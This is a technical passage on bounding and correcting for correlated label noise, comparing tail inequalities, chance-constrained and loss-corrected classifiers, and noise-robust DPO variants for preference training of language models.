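A smaller τ can have the same effect, as long as pᵢ + τ is at least 1 for every label. If every label has a 10% risk of being wrong, a τ of 0.1 is enough, and the constraint holds for any ε up to 98%. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on all labels, offers the same protection.

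The method's limit on the sum of the pᵢ also depends on independence, here between examples. Suppose half of all topics carry a 20% risk of error and the others carry none, so that q is 10%, and that all 1,000 examples come from one randomly drawn topic. With ε = 0.05, the average pᵢ should be at most 0.939 with probability 95%, but half the time it equals 1. The chance constraint still holds when τ is at least 1, because τ times the average loss is then enough on its own.

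### Bounds from averages and covariances

The chance constraint fails when fewer labels are wrong than expected. People who use the labels usually worry that more will be wrong than expected, and the same inequalities cover both cases. In the ten-annotator example, 200 or more labels are wrong with probability 26.4%, and 500 or more with probability 0.16%. The bounds can be compared on these two events.

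Markov's inequality requires only the noise rate. A non-negative quantity with expected value μ is at least a with probability at most μ/a. The expected number of wrong labels is 100, so the probability of 200 or more wrong labels is at most 100/200 = 0.5, and the probability of 500 or more is at most 100/500 = 0.2.

Pelekis and Ramon show that no better general limit exists when the dependence can take any form. In their construction, all n variables equal a/n with probability μ/a and otherwise all equal 0, so the sum reaches a with probability exactly μ/a. Their variables can take values between 0 and 1, but a similar construction works for labels. If a fair coin lands heads, 200 of the 1,000 labels, chosen at random, are wrong, and if it lands tails, every label is correct. Each label then has a 10% chance of being wrong, but 200 are wrong half the time, and someone who knows only q cannot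 rule this out.

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, also uses the variance σ². It limits the probability of exceeding the expected value by s or more to

σ² / (σ² + s²).

The bound holds for correlated errors because the variance includes every covariance. In the example, the variance is 9,000, so the limits are 9,000/19,000 = 0.47 and 9,000/169,000 = 0.053.

When correlations are weak, Cantelli's inequality can be much more informative. The annotation study by Chew and colleagues implied a correlation of about 0.013 between two errors by the same annotator. With that correlation and 100 labels per annotator, the variance of the number of wrong labels is about 206, and the probability of 200 or more wrong labels is at most 2%. Applying the inequality requires estimating the covariances, which takes trusted labels for examples from several annotators.

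Cantelli's inequality is less suitable for rare events, because its bound shrinks only with the inverse square of the distance from the expected value. Jacquet and Zorgati compared it with four exponentially shrinking bounds on random examples with independent variables (*Tight Bound for Sum of Heterogeneous Random Variables*, 2022). Cantelli's bound was better when the probability limit was above roughly 20%, but soon became worse below that. The exponential bounds they tested, including Hoeffding's and Bennett's, all assume independence.

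Tail bounds can also use information about larger groups of labels. Pelekis and Ramon describe a result by Linial and Luria that extends Markov's inequality to groups of k labels. If b labels are wrong, every group of k chosen from them is entirely wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability of b or more wrong labels is therefore at most the expected number of entirely wrong groups of k divided by the number of ways to choose k labels from b.

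For single labels, this is Markov's inequality. For pairs, it gives 0.47 and 0.076 in the example, slightly worse than Cantelli's limits from the same information. For triples, it gives 0.55 and 0.035, so the extra information helps only with the rarer event. Estimating how often three labels are wrong together is also much harder than estimating q.

### Bounds from records of who labelled what

Svante Janson's bound, from *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, can be used when a user knows which errors are independent but not how strongly the others are connected. It uses a dependency graph, in which each label is a point and lines join labels whose errors may depend on each other. In the ten-annotator example, lines join all the labels from the same annotator and no labels from different annotators.

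The next step is to colour the points so that joined points never share a colour. This takes 100 colours here, one for each of an annotator's 100 labels, and each colour then covers ten labels from ten different annotators. The errors within a colour are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each colour separately. Janson combines the results into a single limit of

exp(−2s²/(χn)),

where s is the excess over the expected number of wrong labels and χ is the number of colours. (The sharpest version allows fractional colourings, which make no difference here.) The limits are exp(−0.2) = 0.82 for 200 or more wrong labels and exp(−3.2) = 0.041 for 500 or more.

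In *On Concentration of Probability*, Janson notes that inequalities of this type are useful only when "most" variables are independent. In the example, 90% of all pairs of labels come from different annotators and so have independent errors, but the bound for 200 wrong labels is still no better than Markov's.

When the batches are equal, a simpler approach gives tighter bounds. We can treat each annotator as one observation, whose value is the share of wrong labels in their batch. The ten values are independent and lie between 0 and 1, and each has an expected value of 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, in the sharper form that Pelekis and Ramon give, bounds the two probabilities by 0.64 and 0.0060. The second bound is about a seventh of Janson's for the same records. Janson's method is still useful when dependencies overlap, for example when annotators share some examples and guidelines with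 one group and some with another.

McDiarmid's inequality also has versions for dependency graphs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) derive some in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* by merging dependent variables into groups until the lines between the groups form no loops. For ten separate batches of 100, each batch becomes one group and the limits are the same as Janson's.

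The two bounds differ when the batches have different sizes. Suppose one annotator labels 100 examples, 900 others label one each, and each annotator has a 10% risk of swapping the classes. Janson's bound still needs 100 colours and gives an upper limit of 0.82 on the probability of 200 or more wrong labels. The bound by Zhang and colleagues replaces χn = 100,000 with 100² + 900 = 10,900, which lowers the limit to 0.16. The true probability is about 0.015. The bound by Zhang and colleagues also applies to quantities other than sums, such as the difference between a classifier's training error and its expected error on new examples. Zhang and colleagues use it to limit this difference for training methods whose results change little when one example is removed.

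A dependency graph treats the weakest connection the same as the strongest. With a correlation of 0.013 within each batch, Janson's bound is still 0.82, while Cantelli's is 0.02. Lampert, Ralaivola and Zimin (2018), in *Dependency-dependent Bounds for Sums of Dependent Random Variables*, try to correct this by ignoring connections weaker than a chosen threshold γ, which reduces the number of colours but adds a penalty to the probability bound. For 1,000 labels and an excess of 100 wrong ones, the penalty is about 80,000γ, so γ must be below about 0.00001 for the bound to be informative. They measure the strength of a connection between two label errors by the size of the covariance, which is about 0.001 for a correlation of 0.013 and a noise rate of 10%. This is about a hundred times the limit on γ, so the method cannot ignore these connections and still give an informative bound.

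### The product condition

Another approach is to assume that, for some number δ and every k, the probability that any given k labels are all wrong is at most δᵏ. Impagliazzo and Kabanets (2010), in *Constructive Proofs of Concentration Bounds*, show that the probability that a fraction γ or more of the n labels are wrong is then at most exp(−2n(γ − δ)²), provided γ is at least δ. Panconesi and Srinivasan had proved this in 1997 by a different method.

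The proof by Impagliazzo and Kabanets is a counting argument. It assumes that the labels in a randomly chosen set are unlikely to all be wrong. If a large number of wrong labels were likely, a random set would often consist entirely of wrong ones, so a large number of wrong labels must be unlikely. *Constructive Chernoff Bound*, part of a library of computer-checked proofs, includes a theorem from their paper.

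Independent errors satisfy the condition with δ = q, and so do errors that make each other less likely. For example, if exactly 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and their positions are random, finding one wrong label leaves only 99 among the other 999, so the errors are negatively correlated.

This theorem works poorly for the ten annotators. Each annotator has a probability of 0.1 of getting all 100 labels wrong, so δ must be at least the hundredth root of 0.1, or 0.977. The theorem then gives no limit on the probability of at least k wrong labels for any k below 978. Its sharper form gives the exact probability that all 1,000 labels are wrong, which is one in ten billion, but few users would need that figure.

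Impagliazzo and Kabanets also turn the argument into an algorithm. If too many variables equal 1 too often, the algorithm finds a set of them that tend to equal 1 together. It needs repeated draws of all the variables, but a data set provides only one draw of its label errors. To search for annotators who share a misunderstanding this way, a user would need the same people to label comparable batches many times.

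### Labels that arrive in order

Dependence between errors sometimes fades as they get further apart in the sequence. For example, a tired annotator may make several mistakes in a row and then recover. Mixing coefficients describe this fading by measuring how much the past up to some point can change the probabilities of events at least a certain number of steps later.

*The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses neural networks using a standard construction for such sequences. The construction cuts the sequence into blocks of equal length and keeps every other block, so that the skipped blocks serve as gaps. It then replaces the kept blocks with independent ones, each with the same distribution as the block it replaces. The labels within a block can depend on each other in any way. The replacement adds an error equal to the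 number of kept blocks times the mixing coefficient for a gap of one block. Longer blocks make the coefficient smaller but leave fewer blocks to learn from.

The user must know how quickly the dependence between errors fades, and explicit bounds of this kind can require a lot of data. Lampert and colleagues quote one whose main term is 4 exp(−μs²/8), where s is the excess share of wrong labels and μ is at most half the number of labels. For 1,000 labels and an excess of 10 percentage points, this term is above 2 even if the errors are independent, so the bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

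If dependence stops completely after m steps, Zhang gives a bound of exp(−s²/(2mn)), where s is again the excess number of wrong labels. Suppose the ten annotators' labels are in consecutive batches, but the user doesn't know where each batch starts. The user can take m = 100 and get bounds of 0.95 and 0.45. Knowing where the batches start would reduce these to 0.64 and 0.0060.

### The bounds compared

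| Bound | What the user must know | 200 or more wrong | 500 or more wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | The full joint distribution of errors | 0.264 | 0.0016 |
| Hoeffding, labels as units (invalid here) | q, and that errors are independent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹³⁹ |
| Markov | q | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Linial and Luria, pairs | How often each pair is wrong together | 0.47 | 0.076 |
| Cantelli | q and the covariances | 0.47 | 0.053 |
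| Janson | q and which errors are independent | 0.82 | 0.041 |
| Hoeffding, annotators as units | q, who labelled what, and that annotators are independent | 0.64 | 0.0060 |
| Dependence over at most 100 steps | q and the order of the labels | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Product condition | δ, here 0.977 | No limit | No limit |

A user who can justify several of these bounds may take the lowest. For the probability of 200 or more wrong labels, the lowest is Cantelli's bound, which is nearly twice the true value. For 500 or more, it is the bound that treats annotators as units, which is almost four times the true value.

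The valid bounds are loose, but applying Hoeffding's inequality as if each label were an independent unit is far worse. The resulting bound on the probability of 200 or more wrong labels is more than a hundred million times too low. A user who knows only n and q cannot detect this from the formula, because they would enter the same numbers whether or not the errors were independent.

### A repaired chance constraint

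Cantelli's inequality can replace McDiarmid's in the chance constraint. Let Cᵢⱼ be the covariance between the errors on labels i and j, which for i = j is the variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The loss on the correct labels exceeds t with probability at most ε if

(1/n) Σ pᵢℓᵢ + √((1 − ε)/ε) · (1/n) √(Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ℓᵢℓⱼ) ≤ t.

The first term is the expected loss on the correct labels. The second is the standard deviation of that loss, multiplied by 4.36 when ε is 0.05. The condition holds for any pattern of errors with these probabilities and covariances.

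Like the original method, the repaired constraint keeps the training problem convex, provided that no covariance is negative. The double sum under the root comes from a covariance matrix, so the root is a convex function of the losses. If no covariance is negative, the root also never decreases when a loss increases. The hinge losses are convex, and a convex, nondecreasing function of convex losses is also convex.

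For independent errors, the repair raises the threshold only slightly at ε = 0.05. With 1,000 labels, a noise rate of 10% and a loss of 1 on each label, the threshold is 0.941, compared with 0.939 from Lemma 1. The difference grows for stricter guarantees. At ε = 0.001, the multiplier is 31.6, while τ is 1.86.

However, even weak correlation removes the benefit. If all losses are equal, the average loss on all labels exceeds the expected loss on the correct ones by a tenth. The second term exceeds this difference once the average correlation over all pairs of labels is above about 0.005. The threshold is then higher than the average loss, so the constraint is no tighter than ordinary training. With ten annotators and 100 labels each, only about a tenth of the pairs come from the same person, so the correlation within an annotator's batch can reach about 0.05 before the benefit is lost. The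 correlation of 0.013 from Chew and colleagues' data is below this limit and gives a threshold of 0.963. The correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 that Footman found for a sensitive survey question are above it.

Janson's bound can also repair the constraint, by multiplying the margin in Lemma 1 by √χ. The user then needs to know who labelled each example, but not the covariances. With the same 1,000 labels and noise rate, the repaired constraint is tighter than ordinary training only if nobody labels more than six examples.

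For the ten annotators who swap all or nothing, the Cantelli version gives a threshold of t = 1.31. A tighter inequality would not help, because t must be at least 1. There is a 35% chance that all the labels are correct, and the loss on the correct labels is then the loss on all labels. The constraint may fail only 5% of the time, so it must allow for this case.

The repaired constraint can also favour worse classifiers, because its second term is largest when the losses are concentrated in one annotator's batch. Suppose one annotator has swapped the classes, and compare two classifiers with scores of size 1. A perfect classifier has a loss of 2 on each of that annotator's 100 labels and 0 on the other 900. The other classifier also contradicts 100 labels, but ten from each annotator. It misclassifies ten inputs in each of the nine good batches and 90 in the bad one, or 18% in total.

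| | Perfect classifier | Classifier with 18% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on all labels | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected loss on correct labels | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Second term (ε = 0.05) | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Left-hand side of the constraint | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Training with this constraint would select the second classifier unless the complexity penalty prevented it. The constraint is valid, but it protects against a high loss on the correct labels by spreading the losses evenly, whereas a good classifier should have its losses on the wrong labels. Training against the worst-case p has a similar problem, and correcting the tail bound does not solve it.

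### Uncertain features instead of uncertain labels

Most chance-constrained classifiers assume that the labels are correct but the features are not known exactly. For instance, a blood test may have measurement error while the diagnosis is certain. Many of these classifiers are support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples and use the hinge loss to penalise those that come too close.

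*Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* (Li, Bao and Xing, 2025) starts from a formulation in which each example has its own chance constraint. The example must be on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin with probability at least 1 − ε. The true distribution of the features is usually unknown, so the constraint must hold for every distribution in a specified family, such as all those with a given mean and covariance matrix. This requirement makes the method distributionally robust.

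For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the Chebyshev approach leads to

y(w·μ + b) − √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(wᵀΣw) ≥ 1 − s,

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the example's features and s is the amount by which the classifier may miss the margin, at a cost. The multiplier is the same as in the repaired constraint for labels, because both come from Cantelli's inequality. Here it multiplies the uncertainty in one example's score. The covariances are between the features of that example, such as two measurements from the same machine, and the constraint involves no covariances between examples.

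According to Li, Bao and Xing, later methods replaced Chebyshev's inequality with Bernstein bounds, which use more information and are less conservative. Jacquet and Zorgati's bound, which they also apply to support vector machines, is tighter still but assumes independent variables. A linear score is a weighted sum of features, so the assumption here is about the features of one example, not the labelling errors of different examples. The ten annotators' mistakes would not violate it, but the method would not protect against them either.

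Li, Bao and Xing propose a model that comes closer to the label problem because it has one chance constraint for each class. This reduces the number of constraints from one per example to two, which makes large data sets manageable. They estimate the mean and covariance of each class from the training data and allow for uncertainty in both estimates. They also define core sets, which are small regions near the likely boundary, and exclude unrealistic distributions by considering only those that stay close to these sets on average.

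Wrong labels distort these estimates. If the classes are equally common and a fraction w of the labels in each is wrong, each class's estimated mean moves a fraction w of the way towards the other's. A user who knew w could correct for this, but knowing q is not enough when errors are correlated. If a coordinator assigns examples to the ten annotators at random, each mean stays in place with probability 35% and moves at least a fifth of the way with probability 26%. Li, Bao and Xing assume that examples with the same label are independent draws from one distribution. Confidence regions based on that assumption would be too small to cover such shifts.

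*Chance-Constrained Abnormal Data Cleaning for Robust Classification With Noisy Labels* (2024) applies a chance constraint to mislabelled data. For each class, the method finds a region that examples with that label should rarely fall outside. The region consists of all inputs for which a polynomial stays below a fixed value. With two features, a polynomial of degree two can give an ellipse, and higher degrees allow more complicated shapes. The method discards examples outside the region for their labelled class and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. The paper reports that this correctly removed mislabelled examples and improved standard classifiers' performance.

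The chance constraint here describes where the inputs of a class lie, so the method does not need a tail bound for the number of wrong labels. Correlated errors can still make it fail. Scattered mistakes tend to lie far from most examples with the same label, so a compact region would exclude them. But if an annotator swaps the classes on a whole topic, the mislabelled inputs are similar and form a dense group within each label. With equally common classes and ten equal topics, this group makes up a tenth of the examples with each label. A region that may exclude only 5% of a label's examples must include at least half of the group.

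## Correcting the loss with the known noise rate

The chance constraint still favours worse classifiers after its tail bound is fixed. Another way to use the noise rate is to change the loss so that the effects of wrong labels cancel on average. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives a short formula for this that works with almost any loss. Researchers have since used the same formula to train language models on human preferences.

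### The corrected loss

Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss of a score t when the label is y, and let q be below one half. The corrected loss is

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − q)·ℓ(t, y) − q·ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − 2q),

where y is the label in the data set and −y is the opposite label.

The expected value of the corrected loss is the loss on the true label. To see this, write a for the loss on the true label and b for the loss on the opposite one. With probability 1 − q the annotator gives the true label, and the corrected loss is [(1 − q)a − qb]/(1 − 2q). With probability q the annotator gives the opposite label, and a and b change places. The expected value is therefore

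{(1 − q)[(1 − q)a − qb] + q[(1 − q)b − qa]} / (1 − 2q) = [(1 − q)² − q²]a / (1 − 2q) = a.

The terms in b cancel, and (1 − q)² − q² equals 1 − 2q. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased.

The correction uses the right labels to offset the loss from wrong ones, without finding the wrong labels or reducing their weight. In the earlier example of an input with a score of 2, the hinge loss was 0 for the right label and 3 for the wrong one. With q = 10%, the corrected values are −0.375 and 3.375. A wrong label now adds more loss than before, but nine right labels exactly offset it. The correction works only if the data set contains about the expected share of right labels.

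### Separate rates for the two classes

Natarajan and colleagues allow each class its own error rate. Let ρ₊ be the probability that an input of class +1 receives the label −1, and ρ₋ the probability of the reverse mistake. An unbiased loss must satisfy one equation for each true class:

(1 − ρ₊)·ℓ̃(t, +1) + ρ₊·ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1)

(1 − ρ₋)·ℓ̃(t, −1) + ρ₋·ℓ̃(t, +1) = ℓ(t, −1)

Solving them gives

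ℓ̃(t, +1) = [(1 − ρ₋)·ℓ(t, +1) − ρ₊·ℓ(t, −1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃(t, −1) = [(1 − ρ₊)·ℓ(t, −1) − ρ₋·ℓ(t, +1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The screening test mentioned earlier has error rates of 20% for sick patients and 2% for healthy ones. The corrected loss for a positive result is therefore 1.26 times the loss for "sick" minus 0.26 times the loss for "healthy". For a negative result, it is 1.03 times the loss for "healthy" minus 0.03 times the loss for "sick".

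van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, extended the method to any kind of corruption that a linear transformation can undo. This includes partial labels, where the annotator gives a set of classes that contains the true one. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives a correction for another family of training objectives, with two or more classes, and likewise assumes that the user has estimated the rates correctly.

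### What survives correlated errors

For any fixed classifier, the average corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the true labels, even when the label errors are correlated. The proof above applies to each label separately, and correlation does not change the expected value of an average. The only condition is that every label has probability q of being wrong, whatever the example's features and true class. Both variants of the ten-annotator example meet this condition.

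Feature-dependent errors violate the condition. If the error probability for label i is qᵢ and the user enters q, the expected corrected loss is off by (qᵢ − q)(b − a)/(1 − 2q). Suppose labels on half of all examples have a 20% chance of error and the rest have none, so that q is 10%. A classifier that is wrong on exactly the noisy half and one that is wrong on exactly the error-free half both have a true error rate of 50%, but their expected corrected error rates are 37.5% and 62.5%, respectively.

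Correlation does affect the spread of the estimate. With the 0–1 loss, the average corrected loss is

(d − q)/(1 − 2q),

where d is the share of labels that the classifier contradicts. A perfect classifier contradicts only the wrong labels, so its estimated error is (w − q)/(1 − 2q). With ten annotators, this takes the following values.

| Annotators who swap the classes | Probability | Realised noise fraction w | Estimated error of a perfect classifier |
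|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0% | −12.5% |
| One | 39% | 10% | 0% |
| Two | 19% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Three | 6% | 30% | 25% |
| Four or more | 1% | 40% or more | 37.5% or more |

These estimates average to the correct value of zero, but their standard deviation is 0.119. With independent errors it would be 0.012. The standard deviation would still be 0.119 with a million labels from the same ten people, because the number of annotators who swap the classes would be just as uncertain.

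If a coordinator assigns the examples at random, comparisons between classifiers are more reliable than the estimates themselves. The errors then shift every classifier's estimate in the same direction and multiply the differences between classifiers by about (1 − 2w)/(1 − 2q), which is one half when three annotators swap the classes. The better classifier tends to rank higher if w is below one half.

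The user can also audit the data set at hand to estimate w, then use that estimate in place of q. If one annotator has swapped the classes, checking 200 of the 1,000 labels reduces the standard error for a perfect classifier to about 2.4 percentage points.

Neither remedy works if each annotator labels a separate topic. After one swap, a perfect classifier has an estimated error of 0%, while a classifier that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, has an estimated error of −12.5%. Training would select the second, although it misclassifies a tenth of all inputs. The unbiasedness result still holds, because it applies to a classifier fixed before anyone sees the labels.

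Natarajan and colleagues also analyse a version that updates the classifier after each example. Its guarantee is more sensitive to correlation, because the proof requires each update to be unbiased given all the earlier labels, and the ten annotators' correlated errors violate this requirement.

### The guarantee for independent errors

A training algorithm compares many classifiers on the same labels, so its guarantee must cover all of them at once. For independent errors, Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier with the lowest average corrected loss has an expected loss on correctly labelled new examples of at most

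(lowest expected loss of any available classifier) + 4L′C + 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available classifiers can fit random labels, and L′ is the greatest slope of the corrected loss. With a single noise rate q, L′ is the greatest slope of the original loss divided by 1 − 2q, so it is 1.25 times as large at q = 10% and five times as large at 40%. For a loss between 0 and 1, the last term must also be divided by 1 − 2q because the corrected loss has a wider range, but the published theorem omits this factor.

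Van Rooyen and Williamson conclude that corruption of this kind changes the constants in such bounds but not the rate at which learning improves with more data. They advise first buying the type of label for which the price times the squared maximum of the corrected loss is lowest. For the 0–1 loss, that maximum is (1 − q)/(1 − 2q), or 1.33 at q = 20%, so a label with a 20% risk of error is better value than a clean one if it costs less than 56% as much. Their analysis assumes independent samples. If each annotator may have swapped the classes in all their labels, hiring more annotators would help more than buying more labels from each.

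The complexity term matters in practice because the corrected loss can be negative without limit. For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yt)), the corrected version simplifies to

ln(1 + e^(−yt)) − [q/(1 − 2q)]·yt.

Unlike the ordinary logistic loss, which levels off at zero, the corrected loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the given label. A classifier flexible enough to fit every label, right or wrong, can therefore lower its average corrected loss indefinitely by increasing its scores. Limiting the size of the scores or the number of training steps prevents this.

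*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) explains why the formula is simple. In losses such as the logistic loss, only one term depends on the label, and it is linear in the score. For a linear classifier, the labels therefore affect the loss only through the average of y times x over the data set. With a single noise rate, the correction divides that average by 1 − 2q and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

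The corrected loss also remains convex if the original loss curves equally for both labels at every score, as the logistic and squared losses do. The hinge loss does not, so its corrected version can have local minima. With enough independent data, the average corrected hinge loss is close to a convex function. Natarajan and colleagues therefore propose minimising the largest convex function that lies below the average loss, though they acknowledge that this function is difficult to compute in general. The argument also depends on the average being close to its expected value, which correlated errors can prevent.

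### When the assumed rate is wrong

With one noise rate for both classes and the 0–1 loss, a wrong value of q changes the estimated error rates but not the ranking of classifiers. This is because the estimate (d − q)/(1 − 2q) increases with d, the rate of disagreement with the labels, for any q below one half. If the true noise rate is 10% and the user enters 20%, a perfect classifier gets an estimated error rate of about −17%.

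With separate rates, the ranking depends on the difference between them. Natarajan and colleagues show that minimising the corrected 0–1 loss is equivalent to weighting mistakes on examples labelled +1 by 1 − α and mistakes on those labelled −1 by α, where

α = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2.

For the screening test, α is 0.41, but a user who wrongly assumes equal rates would set it to 0.5. The best classifier under that weighting labels a patient sick only if the probability of sickness is above about 62%, instead of 50%. Overestimating both rates by the same amount would do no harm, because it would not change α.

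With a convex loss, misjudging even a single noise rate can change the ranking of classifiers. The following table shows the expected corrected hinge losses of three classifiers when label errors are independent and the true q is 20%. One classifier is perfect and gives scores of size 3. The other two each misclassify 5% of inputs, one with scores of size 0.6 and the other with scores of size 10.

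| Rate the user enters | Perfect, scores of size 3 | 5% errors, scores of size 0.6 | 5% errors, scores of size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.80 | **0.68** | 2.53 |
| 20% (correct) | **0.00** | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 30% | −1.00 | 0.19 | **−1.93** |

Bold marks the lowest value in each row. Setting the noise rate too low favours small scores, because they limit the loss from wrong labels. Setting it too high rewards large scores so heavily that the reward outweighs the penalty for mistakes.

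Correlated errors can cause the same problem even when the user knows q exactly. In the 35% of cases where none of the ten annotators swaps the classes, a correction for 10% noise is too strong.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, a longer version of their paper, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of wrong rates on six small data sets. They made the true rates equal for both classes, at 0%, 20% or 40%, and gave the algorithms rates that were off by 10 to 40 percentage points. Most accuracies stayed close to those with the correct rates. However, they seem to have moved both rates in the same direction, a kind of mistake that leaves the 0–1 ranking unchanged.

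Correcting the loss requires knowing the noise rates, which is an obstacle in many applications. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck for such methods and proposes a loss that does not need the rates.

### Results on small data sets

The 2018 paper compares the corrected logistic loss with ordinary logistic regression on seven data sets. Natarajan and colleagues flipped labels independently, at rates of 20% for both classes, 40% for both, or 30% for one and 10% for the other. The corrected loss gave higher accuracy in 16 of the 21 comparisons. On a set of spam emails with unequal rates, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 72% for ordinary regression. But on a heart disease set with 40% noise, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 74% for ordinary regression.

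The results are quite different when both classes count equally. Measured by the average of the two classes' accuracies, the corrected loss did better in only five of the 21 comparisons and did worse in all seven at 40% noise. On four of the data sets at that noise rate, it scored between 51% and 54%, hardly better than guessing. Several of the data sets have many more examples of one class than the other, and the paper notes that classifiers tuned for accuracy tended to predict the majority class.

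In these experiments, Natarajan and colleagues chose the noise rates by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that did best on held-out data with noisy labels. Because the algorithm was not given the true rates, the experiments do not show how much knowing them helps. Natarajan and colleagues report that supplying the true rates helped, but do not show those results.

### Preference labels for language models

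Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which an annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A mistaken choice works like a flipped label. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied the corrected loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training on such comparisons.

DPO compares the new model with a fixed reference model. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the reference model's. The score h is this value for the answer the annotator chose minus the value for the other answer. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−βh)), where the constant β controls how far the new model moves from the reference. This is the logistic loss, and a wrong choice by the annotator reverses the sign of h, so the corrected loss is the one above with βh in place of yt. Chowdhury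 and colleagues call the result robust DPO.

The correction changes how strongly each comparison affects the model's training update. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the marked answer being the better one. In ordinary DPO, a comparison's weight in the update is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as p rises. Robust DPO adds q/(1 − 2q) to 1 − p, which is an increase of 0.125 at a noise rate q of 10% and 2 at 40%. An older method, conservative DPO, subtracts q from 1 − p instead, so the weight falls to zero when p reaches 1 − q.

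Robust DPO pushes the model harder towards the annotator's label, whether that label is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this moves the model faster in the right direction on average, since most labels are right. This argument holds only if right and wrong labels affect the same behaviour of the model. If one annotator reverses every comparison on a topic, the stronger push on that topic is always in the wrong direction.

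Their guarantee assumes independent flips at a known rate. It also requires the reference model's answers to be varied enough to reveal the effect of every parameter. For models whose scores are linear in fixed features, the error in the learned parameters is then of order

[1/(1 − 2q)]·√(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times as many at q = 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

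In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers randomly flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 training steps on comparisons drawn from a set of 10,000, completions from robust DPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The correction also helped in a two-stage method that first trains a model to predict preferences and then uses it as a reward. That method scored 0.94 with the correction, 0.78 without it and 0.99 on clean data.

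The other experiment used real comparisons of chatbot answers, whose noise rate was unknown. The researchers tried four values with robust DPO and chose the one that worked best, 10%. They then measured how often another language model preferred each trained model's answers to the ones that annotators had chosen. For Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved this win rate by 51% over the starting model, ordinary DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. Conservative DPO also used the value chosen for robust DPO, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

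*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to a version of DPO that scores separate segments of each answer. The printed formula has the same loss in both terms, so it reduces to the original loss. The second term should use the loss with the two answers swapped.

### Flip rates that vary by example

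A single flip rate is unrealistic if some comparisons are harder than others. In principle, the corrected loss can use a different rate for each example, but these rates are difficult to find out. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a version in which the rates are functions of the input, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) notes that the correction is unbiased when the user knows the rates for each example. The correction also works for rates above one half. If every label on a topic is wrong, entering a rate of 100% turns the corrected loss into the ordinary loss on the opposite label.

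Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to learn them during training. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a flip probability qₓ for each comparison from the length of the answers, how predictable the language model finds them, and how strongly it prefers one to the other. It does not use the unbiased formula. Instead it maximises the probability of the labels that the annotators actually gave, which means minimising

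−ln[(1 − qₓ)p + qₓ(1 − p)].

For any qₓ above zero, this loss stays finite even if the model confidently rejects the marked answer, so one wrong label can do only limited damage. The comparison has no effect when qₓ is exactly one half, and above one half, training pushes the model towards the other answer. FA-DPO alternately updates the flip probabilities and the language model.

Xu and colleagues tested it by flipping the preferences in two public data sets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. The table shows how often the trained models ranked unaltered test pairs correctly.

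| Language model | Data set | Flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B | HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

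The gains in the quality of generated answers were smaller on UltraFeedback. With 40% of preferences flipped, Pythia-1B's answers beat those of the starting model 70% of the time after FA-DPO, 67% after conservative DPO, 64% after DPO and 58% after robust DPO.

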